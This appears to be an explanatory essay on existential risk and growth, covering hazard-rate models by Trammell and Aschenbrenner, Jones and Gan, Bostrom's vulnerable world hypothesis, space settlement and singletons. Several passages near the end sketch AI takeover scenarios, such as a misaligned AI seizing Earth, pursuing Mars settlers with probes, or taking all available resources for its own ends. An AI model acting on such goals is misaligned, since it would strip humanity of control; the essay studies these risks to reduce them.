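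The economy in the model has two sectors, one for consumption goods and one for safety goods. Workers can produce either kind, and scientists can improve the technology of either sector. The hazard rate is

$$\delta_t=\bar\delta\,C_t^{\varepsilon}H_t^{-\beta},$$

where $C_t$ is the output of consumption goods, $H_t$ is the output of safety goods, and $\bar\delta$, $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.4. If both outputs double, the hazard rate rises by about 7%, so growth is dangerous if society keeps dividing its resources in the same way. If consumption doubles and safety goods quadruple, the hazard rate falls by about 19%.

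Richer people have a reason to make that shift, because extra consumption matters less to them while staying alive matters at least as much. Economists often represent this with the utility function

$$u(C)=\frac{C^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma},$$

in which a consumption level of 1 makes life just barely worth living, and a higher $\gamma$ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. If $\gamma$ is 2, someone who consumes 2 units a year would give up 1% of a year's consumption for about 3.7 extra days of life. Someone who consumes 20 units would give up 1% for less than five extra hours.

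In *Securing posterity*, published by Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner describes the result without equations. A poor society spends nearly everything on consumption, so risk grows with the economy. As people become richer, they move resources into safety, and risk eventually falls even though the economy is still growing.

Faster growth therefore raises the yearly risk at first but improves the chance of long-run survival. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this as accepting more danger per year in return for fewer dangerous years. Aschenbrenner also found that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy is much more dangerous and research soon yields less and less.

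Thorstad objected in 2022 that the model is wrong to treat consumption as the cause of risk. Consumption may drive climate change, but the risks that most worry pessimists come from technology. Consuming less would do little to prevent deaths from an engineered virus, for example, which could kill as many people in a thrifty society as in a lavish one.

He also thought the model too optimistic about safety technology. In Aschenbrenner's equation, safety goods only reduce risk, but safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, methods for predicting how a virus might evolve could help scientists prepare a vaccine or help someone make a worse virus.

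Thorstad also doubted whether real societies divide their resources in the best way, as the society in the model does. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* gave a reason to share this doubt. States may pay for dangerous weapons however much their citizens consume, because they fear being conquered and greater wealth would not remove that fear.

### Passing through dangerous levels faster

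In their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make technology the source of the danger, and they believe the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. They begin with state risk alone and no safety policy. The hazard rate $\delta(A)$ depends only on the level of technology, $A$, which rises without limit. "Technology" here includes things that reduce risk, such as vaccines and advances in game theory that might help prevent a nuclear war.

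Cumulative risk, $X$, can be added up over time or over levels of technology:

$$X=\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA.$$

The speed of progress is $\dot A$, so $1/\dot A$ is the time it takes to advance by one unit. The second integral multiplies the hazard at each level by the time humanity spends there, and adds up the results. In the ten-level example, each level has a hazard of 1% a year for ten years, so it contributes 0.1. The total is 1, which gives a survival probability of $e^{-1}$, or 37%.

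Moving faster through some of the levels reduces their contribution to cumulative risk and leaves the contribution of the others unchanged. If cumulative risk is finite, any such acceleration lowers it, even if progress leads to more dangerous levels first. Suppose humanity faces a risk of 0.1% a year for 50 years, then 0.5% a year for 50 years, then none. Skipping the first 50 years would immediately make the hazard rate five times as high, but it would lower cumulative risk from 0.30 to 0.25 and raise the chance of survival from 74% to 78%.

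Faster progress lowers the risk only if humanity stays ahead of its original schedule. If it finished the first stage in 25 years but still reached safety in year 100, it would spend 75 years in the more dangerous stage, and its chance of survival would drop to 67%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore find that a temporary boost to technology, followed by a return to the original path, can raise or lower risk.

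If cumulative risk is infinite, the chance of surviving for ever is zero, and a temporary acceleration does not change that. A permanent acceleration might raise it. Suppose the hazard rate is $1/A$ a year, where $A$ is the level of technology. If technology grows as $1+t$, cumulative risk is infinite, but if it grows as $(1+t)^2$, cumulative risk is 1 and humanity has a 37% chance of surviving for ever.

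If technology stagnates permanently at any level with a positive hazard rate, that rate continues forever and catastrophe becomes certain, although continued growth might have led to safety. Going back to an earlier level of technology would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower at first, but humanity would then have to face the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If such shocks kept happening, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

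The stagnation result is correct, but a catastrophe that is certain to happen eventually could still be far off. At a constant hazard of one in ten million a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 7 million years. The result also does not apply to a world that stops developing weapons but keeps improving its diplomacy and disease surveillance, because its hazard rate could continue to fall.

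### When people can buy safety

So far nothing in the model explains why advanced technology should be safe. To supply a reason, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner, an idealised decision-maker who balances consumption against safety. Let $A_t$ now be the most that people could consume and $x_t$ the share of it that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, perhaps by banning risky methods of production or paying for pandemic detection. Consumption and the hazard rate are

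$$C_t=A_tx_t,\qquad \delta_t=\bar\delta A_t^{\alpha}x_t^{\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ is positive and $\beta$ is greater than both $\alpha$ and 1.

In their main illustration, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the hazard rate if $x$ stays the same, and halving $x$ at a given level of technology cuts the hazard rate to a quarter. If technology doubles and people halve $x$ to keep their consumption at its old level, the hazard rate falls by half. Because $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, people can always become safer by spending the gains from growth on safety. If $\beta$ were no greater than $\alpha$, humanity could survive only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

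At first the planner sets $x$ to 1 and sacrifices nothing, because people are poor and consumption is very valuable to them. The hazard rate rises with technology. After a certain date the planner starts to reduce $x$, choosing it so that

$$C_t^{1-\gamma}=\beta\,\delta_t\,v_t,$$

where $v_t$ is the expected value of the future, discounted by the planner. The left side measures the benefit of consuming a slightly larger share, and the right side measures the harm from the extra risk.

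If $\gamma$ is greater than 1, the left side shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. The value of the future levels off, because there is a limit to how good a year of life can be. The hazard rate therefore has to fall towards zero to keep the two sides equal. In the long run it falls at a rate of

$$\frac{(\beta-\alpha)(\gamma-1)}{\beta+\gamma-1}\,g,$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of technology. A steady exponential decline keeps cumulative risk finite, so humanity has a positive chance of surviving for ever.

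If $\gamma$ is 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to $1/t$, which is too slow for the total hazard over time to be finite. If $\gamma$ is less than 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the benefit of consumption, and the hazard rate settles at a positive level. Long-run survival is possible in the model only if $\gamma$ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

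They also assume 2% growth and a 2% discount rate. Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate is about 0.1% a year in 2024, the Stern Review's figure, and begins to fall around 2049. From 2024 onwards, humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding every human-made catastrophe. Leaping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

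These numbers show how the model works, but they are not forecasts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of them so that the hazard rate would be 0.1% today and peak a few decades from now. They did not derive today's rate or the date of the peak from evidence about actual dangers.

In this model, faster growth reduces risk partly by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. It also makes people rich enough sooner to want strict safety policies, and it makes the future more valuable, so a planner who expects faster growth will accept larger sacrifices now. These last two effects don't require much concern for distant generations, since they hold even when the planner discounts the future at an ordinary rate.

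The sacrifices eventually become enormous. At the long-run rates implied by the simulation, $x$ falls by 1.2% a year. After two centuries at that rate, people would consume only about 9% of what they could. They would still be about five times as rich as at the start, because technology would have grown faster than $x$ fell. People that rich might agree to give up nine tenths of what they could consume, but no society has ever made a similar sacrifice for safety.

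Slower growth can make survival impossible even if technology never stops advancing. With the simulation's values, if technology grew only as a power of time, $t^k$, survival would require $k$ to be more than 5. If $k$ were 4, people would become richer without limit, but they would buy additional safety so slowly that cumulative risk would still be infinite.

The shape of the utility function can also reverse the conclusion about whether to speed up technological progress. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the other values stay the same. Catastrophe is then certain with or without further progress, but progress brings it sooner. With progress, the hazard rate approaches 0.5% a year, so humanity can expect to last about another 200 years. If it had stopped at an early level of technology with a risk of 0.01% a year, it could have expected to last 10,000 years.

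Whatever the value of $\gamma$, the model also depends on the assumption that safety spending can push the hazard rate arbitrarily close to zero.

### Safeguards that fall behind

The results about speed assume that everything relevant to risk accelerates together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. The hazard rate is

$$\delta_t=A_tx_t,\qquad x_t=(1+t)^{-2},$$

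where $x_t$ now stands for safeguards that improve at their own pace, regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of surviving for ever is about 14%. If technology speeds up to $(1+t)^{1.5}$, cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero.

Some real safeguards probably behave like this. Rival states, for example, may take decades to learn to trust each other's inspections, however quickly their laboratories work. The counterexample therefore seriously limits any argument for speeding up technology in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that encouraging vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may well lower risk more than speeding up or slowing down all technology.

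Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply to the counterexample that policy can respond to technology. Safeguards will not fall behind in this way if a planner sets them in light of the danger. Thorstad's doubt about real allocation applies here too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could reduce or overturn their result, and in a note they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from optimal even by the standards of people who discount the future at a conventional rate.

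In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture that the Australian Treasury published, the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh explains why safety might get too little money. Future people have the most to lose from extinction, but they can't vote or pay anyone to prevent it. Every country benefits when one country reduces the risk, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Companies can sell powerful technology, but much of the benefit of making it safe goes to rivals and later generations.

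The gap between actual and justified spending appears to be large. According to Leigh, some versions of a 2025 model by the economist Charles Jones justify spending 1% of GDP each year on reducing existential risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing. For the whole world, that would be around a trillion dollars a year. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about 100 million dollars specifically on existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a great underestimate for their purposes, because regulations also cost money and many safety measures have other aims. But actual spending would have to be 10,000 times Ord's estimate to close the gap.

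When companies compete, greater wealth can increase the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence. Above a certain market size, they race to build it even though the expected value of succeeding is negative. A planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model becomes more careful as the stakes rise, but these companies cannot count on their rivals to do the same.

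This means that evidence about what governments and companies actually do matters more to the argument than the optimal path in the model. None of this shows that slowing technology down would be safer, because a government that handles fast progress badly might also waste the time it gained from slow progress.

### When the danger is in the steps

For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress as well as its level:

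$$\delta_t=\bar\delta A_t^{\alpha}\dot A_t^{\zeta}x_t^{\beta}.$$

The new exponent, $\zeta$, determines how much the yearly risk rises when technologies are introduced faster. If $\zeta$ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so cumulative risk stays the same. With no change in policy, acceleration lowers cumulative risk if $\zeta$ is less than 1 and raises it if $\zeta$ is greater than 1.

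The table below applies this to the ten levels and ten experiments. In the last column, humanity stops halfway and stays there forever.

| Source of risk | Survival at normal speed | At double speed | Stopping halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| State risk, 1% a year at each level | 37% | 61% | 0 |
| Ten experiments, $\zeta$ = 0.5 | 35% | 47% | 59% |
| Ten experiments, $\zeta$ = 1 | 35% | 35% | 59% |
| Ten experiments, $\zeta$ = 2 | 35% | 12% | 59% |

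The value of $\zeta$ could be low if laboratories working at the same time share one monitoring system, which would make each experiment safer. It could be high if they overwhelm the few inspectors available or combine several new technologies before anyone understands how they interact.

Policy can make faster progress safer here too. Once the planner has begun to pay for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as

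$$\zeta<1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma-1}.$$

With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1.5, the limit is 5, compared with 1 without policy. Policy raises the limit because faster progress increases the danger at each moment, so the planner spends more on safety, and that spending protects against all the experiments under way.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their equation exaggerates this effect. Testing wastewater for new diseases can reduce the danger from many laboratories at once, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. They say their model is "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk, and its high limit for $\zeta$ should offer little reassurance.

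In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which growth rate minimises risk, and find that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". They criticise earlier work for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe, when people already live with risky technologies. According to a passage of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter commentary, faster growth lowers state risk but raises transition risk if doubling the rate of experimentation more than doubles the hazard. There can then be a limit to the safest growth rate, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

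A positive rate may still be very low. Suppose $\zeta$ is 2 and that, at today's pace, the path to safety carries a cumulative state risk of 0.4 and a cumulative transition risk of 0.1. The safest pace is then twice today's, which halves the state risk, doubles the transition risk, and raises the chance of survival from 61% to 67%. But if the state risk is 0.001 and the transition risk is 0.4, the safest pace is one twentieth of today's, and slowing to it would raise the chance of survival from 67% to 96%.

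2PM concludes that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions", but the result it quotes does not support this. That result rules out zero growth but leaves open that an enormous slowdown might be the safest course. Whether a slowdown is safer depends on how much of the danger is state risk, which most estimates of existential risk do not separate from other risk.

### Jones's models and the case for stopping

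Jones's 2016 paper included a "Russian roulette" model of pure transition risk, in which each new technology has a small chance of killing everyone. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's notation, $\zeta$ is 1 and the hazard rate is proportional to the percentage growth of technology. Faster growth doesn't change the total risk of reaching a given level of technology, because getting there takes the same number of discoveries.

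If $\gamma$ is greater than 1, the planner in Jones's model advances technology only to a finite level and then stops for good, because each further discovery would bring less benefit to people who are already rich and would put more at risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the same condition leads the planner to spend on safety. The recommendations differ because stopping is safe in Jones's model but fatal in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's.

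Jones's 2024 paper, *The AI Dilemma*, applies similar reasoning to AI that could greatly increase growth but might cause extinction. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* summarises his finding that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious, and that even infinite wealth might not justify the danger. In the utility function given earlier, if $\gamma$ is 2, people who consume 20 units a year have a utility of 0.95. Unlimited consumption could raise it only to 1, so they should accept at most a 5% chance of extinction for it. If $\gamma$ is 1, utility has no upper limit, and raising consumption from 20 to 400 units would justify up to a 50% chance of extinction.

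Longer lives are an exception in Jones's analysis. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but extra years of life do not lose value in the same way. In the example with $\gamma$ at 2, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify accepting up to a 50% chance of extinction, even if consumption stayed the same. This calculation includes only people already alive. Someone who also valued the generations that extinction would prevent would accept a much smaller risk.

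### When waiting makes the step safer

The ten experiments were equally dangerous however long humanity waited to try them, but in reality research might make a dangerous step safer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes safety progress among the factors that determine when to build AI far more capable than humans. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

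Suppose, for example, that a transition would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe today, safety research halves that risk every five years, and waiting carries a state risk of 0.5% a year. Going ahead immediately gives humanity an 80% chance of survival. Waiting about twelve years raises that to about 91%, but waiting thirty years gives only 86%, because the accumulated state risk outweighs the extra safety gained after year twelve. If research halved the risk only every fifty years, any wait would lower the chance of survival.

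In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the interests of people who already exist, rather than humanity's chance of survival. Many of these people will die of age or disease before a long delay ends, so he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If medicine were about to slow age-related decline by 90%, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people would live to see the result. In the version he posted online, he warns that other important factors would matter to an overall judgement.

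Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to move quickly until general AI is possible, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Pausing then could be more useful than pausing earlier if researchers learn most from studying the system they are about to deploy.

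Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies how a developer uses the extra time from a delay. In the scenario, full-speed development of advanced AI has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. This figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. Gan considers a company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the original path of development. Computing power keeps growing during the delay, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for development that would have taken half without the delay. It can use the rest to continue safety research.

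If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to satisfy Gan's limits on monthly risk and total delay, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Nobody has measured how productive such research is, and if it is much less productive than that, no plan can satisfy both limits. A pause in which the company does no safety research leaves the remaining steps as dangerous as before and gives the company's existing models more time to cause a catastrophe.

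## What could make risk fall and stay low

In the economic models, the hazard rate falls because people become rich enough to pay for safety. Other writers hope that wiser institutions, settlements in space, the completion of technological development or a world authority will reduce the risk. To end a time of perils, any of these would have to push the risk per century far below most current estimates and keep it there for a very long time. Bostrom's picture of invention gives a reason to expect that the danger will continue without such a change.

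### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that bring both benefits and harms, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his 2013 paper, he warned that a civilisation that keeps drawing before it has global coordination, surveillance or control over dangerous information may eventually draw a black ball.

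In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have tried to keep the method secret, but others would have found it. A government could have closed its physics departments, but the people it expelled would have guessed why. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and the authorities execute anyone caught with forbidden materials. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

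Bostrom's **vulnerable world hypothesis** is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and countries cannot reliably solve coordination problems when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

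He describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

| Bostrom's label | How the devastation happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass and batteries |
| Type-2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
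| Type-2b | Very many people gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up | Ordinary emissions that warm the planet by 15 or 20°C |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people decide to use it | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

The physics experiment is a transition risk because the danger ends once the experiment proves harmless. Nuclear bombs that are easy to make are a state risk because each year someone new might use one. Bostrom says such a vulnerability can close if people invent an affordable defence. If no defence is possible, the world stays vulnerable as long as people remember how to make the weapon.

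Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His threshold for devastation is well below an existential catastrophe. It includes the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true even if the risk of existential catastrophe were low. Bostrom mentions a stronger version about existential catastrophe but does not argue that it is true.

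### Policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals much more effectively, and governing states globally. He expects little from the first two. Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones can give people more time but does not solve the problem if destruction remains easier than defence.

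Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the risk from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how powerful such a weapon would be. It might let one person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is therefore uncertain by several factors of ten. Halving the number of attackers is only about 0.3 of a tenfold step, so if the uncertainty spans three to six steps, it prevents devastation in about 5% to 10% of cases.

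Effective policing could mean what Bostrom calls a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious activity, and officers would intervene. He calculates that this would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. Global governance would also be necessary, because some states might refuse to watch their citizens and others might be the threat themselves. Bostrom thinks the two together would protect against most vulnerabilities.

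Policing would have to be almost perfect for the worst weapons. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people today. Suppose each of them makes one attempt in an 80-year life, which makes 100 attempts a year in total, and a single success would kill everyone. If the police stopped 99.9% of attempts, the risk of extinction would still be nearly 10% a year. To reduce it to 0.1% per century, they would have to miss no more than one attempt in ten million. If each attack could destroy only one city, stopping 99.9% would mean losing about one city every ten years, which would be terrible but would not end humanity.

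Bostrom also argues that the system would have to exist in advance, since someone might use a dangerous discovery within hours or days of its publication. States could build the system and leave most of its powers unused until an emergency, but he admits that this would make oppression more likely. Surveillance could help despots put down rebellions. Followers of a harmful ideology or an interest group might also capture a world government and never let anyone try an alternative.

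The chance of permanent tyranny is part of the existential risk that such a system is supposed to reduce. If a world government removed every other danger but had a 1% chance per century of becoming a permanent tyranny, the hazard rate would still be 1% per century. To lower that chance, Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. Both ideas are sensible, but he doesn't estimate how much they would help, and he leaves open whether the world should build such a system.

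### Antidotes and the liberal reply

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online essay defending political liberty and technological progress, argues that dangerous inventions usually have more than one remedy. Surveillance of laboratories might prevent bioterrorism, but so might cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or genetically improved immune systems. The essay concludes that if every dangerous invention has a remedy waiting to be discovered, humanity should develop many technologies quickly and in parallel, so that the remedies arrive in time.

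Drawing many balls at once helps because a danger and its antidote may come out together, but the benefit can be small. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains ten black balls and a separate antidote for each. A black ball is fatal unless its antidote is drawn earlier or at the same time. If people draw one ball at a time, each antidote has an even chance of coming before its black ball, and humanity has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving all ten. Drawing ten at a time raises that chance only to roughly 1 in 400.

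Faster progress helps much more if humanity can survive for a while without a defence. At a risk of 1% a year, waiting 50 years for a defence carries a 39% chance of catastrophe, while waiting five years carries 5%. The economic models of state risk show the same effect, which depends on the defences speeding up along with the dangers.

The essay also assumes that a civilisation with every possible technology would be safe. Bostrom does not rule out that destruction would still be easier than protection even at technological maturity. In that case, at least one danger would have no technological defence, and faster progress would only bring it sooner.

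The essay also argues that governments are bad at choosing which technologies to hold back. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers might stop companies that want to generate power, such as GE and Hitachi, while North Korea and Iran ignored it. This is more of a problem for treaties, which states can ignore, than for a government that could enforce its rules everywhere. But such a government's mistakes would also apply everywhere. If it banned research that would have led to an antidote, no independent organisation could continue the work. The essay concludes that Bostrom's plan would probably increase existential risk overall. That is possible, but it depends on how often the government would make such mistakes and how quickly it would correct them.

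### Wisdom and civilisational virtues

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord agrees, and compares humanity to a young person who still lacks virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. He thinks humanity as a whole could acquire these even if individuals changed little. For example, a parliament could have rules that make it plan further ahead than most of its members would.

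Thorstad replies in *High risk, low reward* that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why such virtues should grow so much, or how they would reduce the risk far enough. He uses unity as a test case, since separate countries each have a reason to let others pay for safety. If the world united, a government that now represents 5% of the world's population would represent twenty times as many people. For India or China, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Thorstad infers that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important for large countries.

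When survival becomes more valuable, risk may not fall in proportion. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, with the parameter values in their main illustration, a planner would choose a hazard rate about eleven times lower if survival became twenty times as valuable. That would reduce a risk of 20% per century to about 1.8%, still far above the level Thorstad thinks pessimists need.

His limit applies only to the motive for paying for safety. Unity could also remove dangers that come from rivalry between states. If no separate states remained, there could be no nuclear war or arms race between them, however little people cared about extinction. Unity could reduce these risks by much more than twentyfold. It would do less to reduce the risk from a small group with an engineered virus.

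Patience could increase the motive far more, if governments gave future people the same weight as people alive now. Bostrom points out that even a world state would gain only a small part of the benefit of preventing extinction, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born. His lowest figure for the number of future lives, $10^{16}$, is about a million times the number of people alive now.

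Thorstad accepts that institutions can make politics somewhat more patient. To represent future generations, some countries have appointed commissioners and others have held citizens' assemblies. But he expects voters to reject a government that is much more patient than they are. This objection is strong for the near future but weaker over many centuries, because people's attitudes may change.

Even if humanity became very wise, it would have to stay wise for the risk to stay low. Suppose the risk is 0.01% in a wise century and 20% in a careless one, and one century in fifty is careless. The average risk is then about 0.4% per century, nearly all of it from the careless centuries. An institution that made careless centuries rarer would therefore lower the average much more than making the wise centuries safer would.

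### Settling other worlds

Sagan thought every civilisation that survived would have to spread into space. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has since defended the idea at length. With settlements on many planets, a disaster on one would leave people alive on the others.

The protection could be very strong if the dangers were independent. Suppose there are ten self-sufficient settlements, each with a 20% chance of destruction per century. The chance of losing all ten in the same century is about one in ten million. But if some other danger had a 1% chance per century of destroying every settlement at once, the total risk would be at least 1%, however many settlements there were. Eubanks's hard drives have the same limitation.

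Thorstad thinks settling other planets would leave most of the risk that worries pessimists in place. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten one planet at a time, but removing all natural risk would reduce Ord's estimate of total existential risk this century only from about 16.67% to 16.66%. An engineered disease could travel between planets with passengers, and a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth could probably defeat a few people on Mars easily. Settlements around distant stars might have years to prepare for an attack, but humanity will not have them for many millennia, and the pessimist's argument requires the danger to end much sooner.

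In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) replies that distance would often prevent attacks and also remove reasons for them. He compares distant settlements to Bolivia and Bhutan, which don't go to war with each other because they have so little to do with one another. Laser weapons might reach across the inner solar system, but a commenter on the post cites an estimate that, against targets that can react, they would work only up to about one light-second, which is less than the distance to the Moon.

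Rendall's main argument is about dangers that travel as information, such as harmful ideologies or the code for a misaligned AI. Ord thinks a misaligned AI that affected one planet would probably affect them all. Rendall answers that information can do harm only if someone receives it. Some groups would settle other worlds to get away from Earth, and some might refuse all contact with it as a precaution. With enough settlements, humanity could have a long future even if only a few survived.

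This works against a dangerous message but less well against a machine that can travel. Another comment points out that an AI could send probes, and that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall doubts that an AI would bother to attack a few isolated settlements, but an AI that wanted to use all the available matter and energy for its own ends would have the same reason to take a settlement's resources as to take the Earth's.

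Isolation is also expensive. Lankhof's *Security Among the Stars* recommends stopping local catastrophes from spreading between settlements, but warns that security trades off against economic viability. A young settlement might need machinery and spare parts from Earth for a long time, but it could still be useful if it could outlast a nuclear winter on Earth and then send people back.

Rendall suggests that some settlements might survive by giving up modern technology. That seems unlikely on a world where people need machines to breathe. Where it was possible, it would prevent extinction, but if the survivors never regained advanced technology, they would be in what Bostrom classifies as permanent stagnation, which is also an existential catastrophe.

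More settlements could even increase some risks. If an accident set off a collapse of the vacuum, the collapse would spread through space and eventually destroy every settlement in its path. If a million settlements each had a one in a billion chance per century of causing such an accident, the total risk would be 0.1% per century. The distance that protects settlements from each other would also make Bostrom's system of surveillance much harder to run. No central government could prevent these accidents by watching settlements that were light-years apart, because its information would always be years out of date.

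### Technological maturity

Bostrom expects a civilisation that reached technological maturity in good condition to be fairly safe, because it would have many colonies, few dangerous technologies left to discover and superintelligent advice. The colonies would help only against dangers that cannot spread to all of them.

A civilisation that has finished inventing faces no further risk from new technologies, but the last inventions before that point are not safer than earlier ones. Suppose each invention is a ball drawn from an urn of 1,000, and exactly one ball is black, representing a catastrophic technology. The chance that the next ball is black is 1 in 1,000 at first, 1 in 500 after 500 safe draws, and 100% if the black ball is the only one left.

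If people do not know whether the urn contains a black ball, a long run of safe draws should lower their estimate of the total risk ahead. If they start by assuming a 50% chance that it contains one, the chance that a black ball is still to come falls to about 9% after 900 safe draws, and to zero when the urn is empty. But an empty urn ends only the risk from new discoveries. People would still have the weapons they had already invented, and would need defences against them or a way to stop anyone from using them.

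Foresight helps only if people can act on it. Bostrom accepts this, but he expects a mature civilisation to be able to act against most threats. This is plausible for asteroids and accidents, but less clear for conflict between groups that all have superintelligent advice, since each could use that advice to plan an attack as well as a defence.

Bostrom answers that if maturity without a single coordinating authority would lead to irreversible decline, a civilisation that avoided a flawed realisation must have solved its coordination problems. This follows only because he already classifies a mature civilisation that is bound to decline as a flawed realisation. The argument shows that civilisations that avoid a flawed realisation would be fairly safe, but it does not show how many would avoid one.

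### A single authority, perhaps run by AI

Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top a **singleton**. It might be a democratic world government, a dominant state or a superintelligent machine. He notes that political units have grown over history, from bands of hunter-gatherers to city states, nations and international organisations, and that this trend could end in a singleton if it continues. The trend is suggestive, but we can't tell from it how long a singleton would last.

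How long the authority lasts matters because the safety would end with it. At a constant risk of 0.1% per century, humanity could expect to last about 100,000 years, roughly ten times as long as farming has existed. A human government would have to go through thousands of changes of leadership in that time without a disastrous one.

Superintelligent AI might avoid that problem if it could copy itself exactly and enforce a constitution indefinitely, as *Beyond Existential Risk* argues. It would retain the reason for each rule, and its enforcement would not weaken over time. Because such a system could also arrive much sooner than settlements around other stars, it is the most promising candidate for an early, large and lasting fall in risk.

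Thorstad leaves aside the possibility of an AI that could enforce rules for a very long time. Rendall thinks this omission puts "a big asterisk" on Thorstad's conclusion. He is right that Thorstad's case against a time of perils is incomplete until it addresses this possibility, since Thorstad's objections to wisdom and space settlement do not apply to such an AI. But supporters of the time of perils hypothesis still have to show that someone could build one safely.

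Building such a system would itself be a transition risk. Suppose it carried a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, which is Ord's figure for AI over the next hundred years, and all other dangers together carried a constant 7% per century. If the system then removed those other dangers for good, humanity would have a 90% chance of long-run survival. Without it, the chance of survival would fall to about 86% after two centuries and keep falling. On these numbers, building the system is the better choice, but only if it works as intended and nothing else would have reduced the other dangers. The comparison also leaves out what kind of world the system would preserve.

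### Low risk after a lock-in

A system that kept the hazard rate low for thousands of centuries would have to withstand attempts to overthrow or weaken it. Some of those attempts might come from people trying to correct a serious mistake. The features that would make a good system last, such as exact copying and complete surveillance, would also make a bad one last.

A permanent tyranny might have a far lower annual risk of extinction than we have today, because it could forbid dangerous research, leave no rival states to fight, and watch everyone closely enough to stop terrorists. Under Bostrom's definition, though, the existential catastrophe would already have happened when the regime became impossible to remove. The hazard rate measures the chance of a first catastrophe, so it would no longer measure any risk that people living under the regime still faced.

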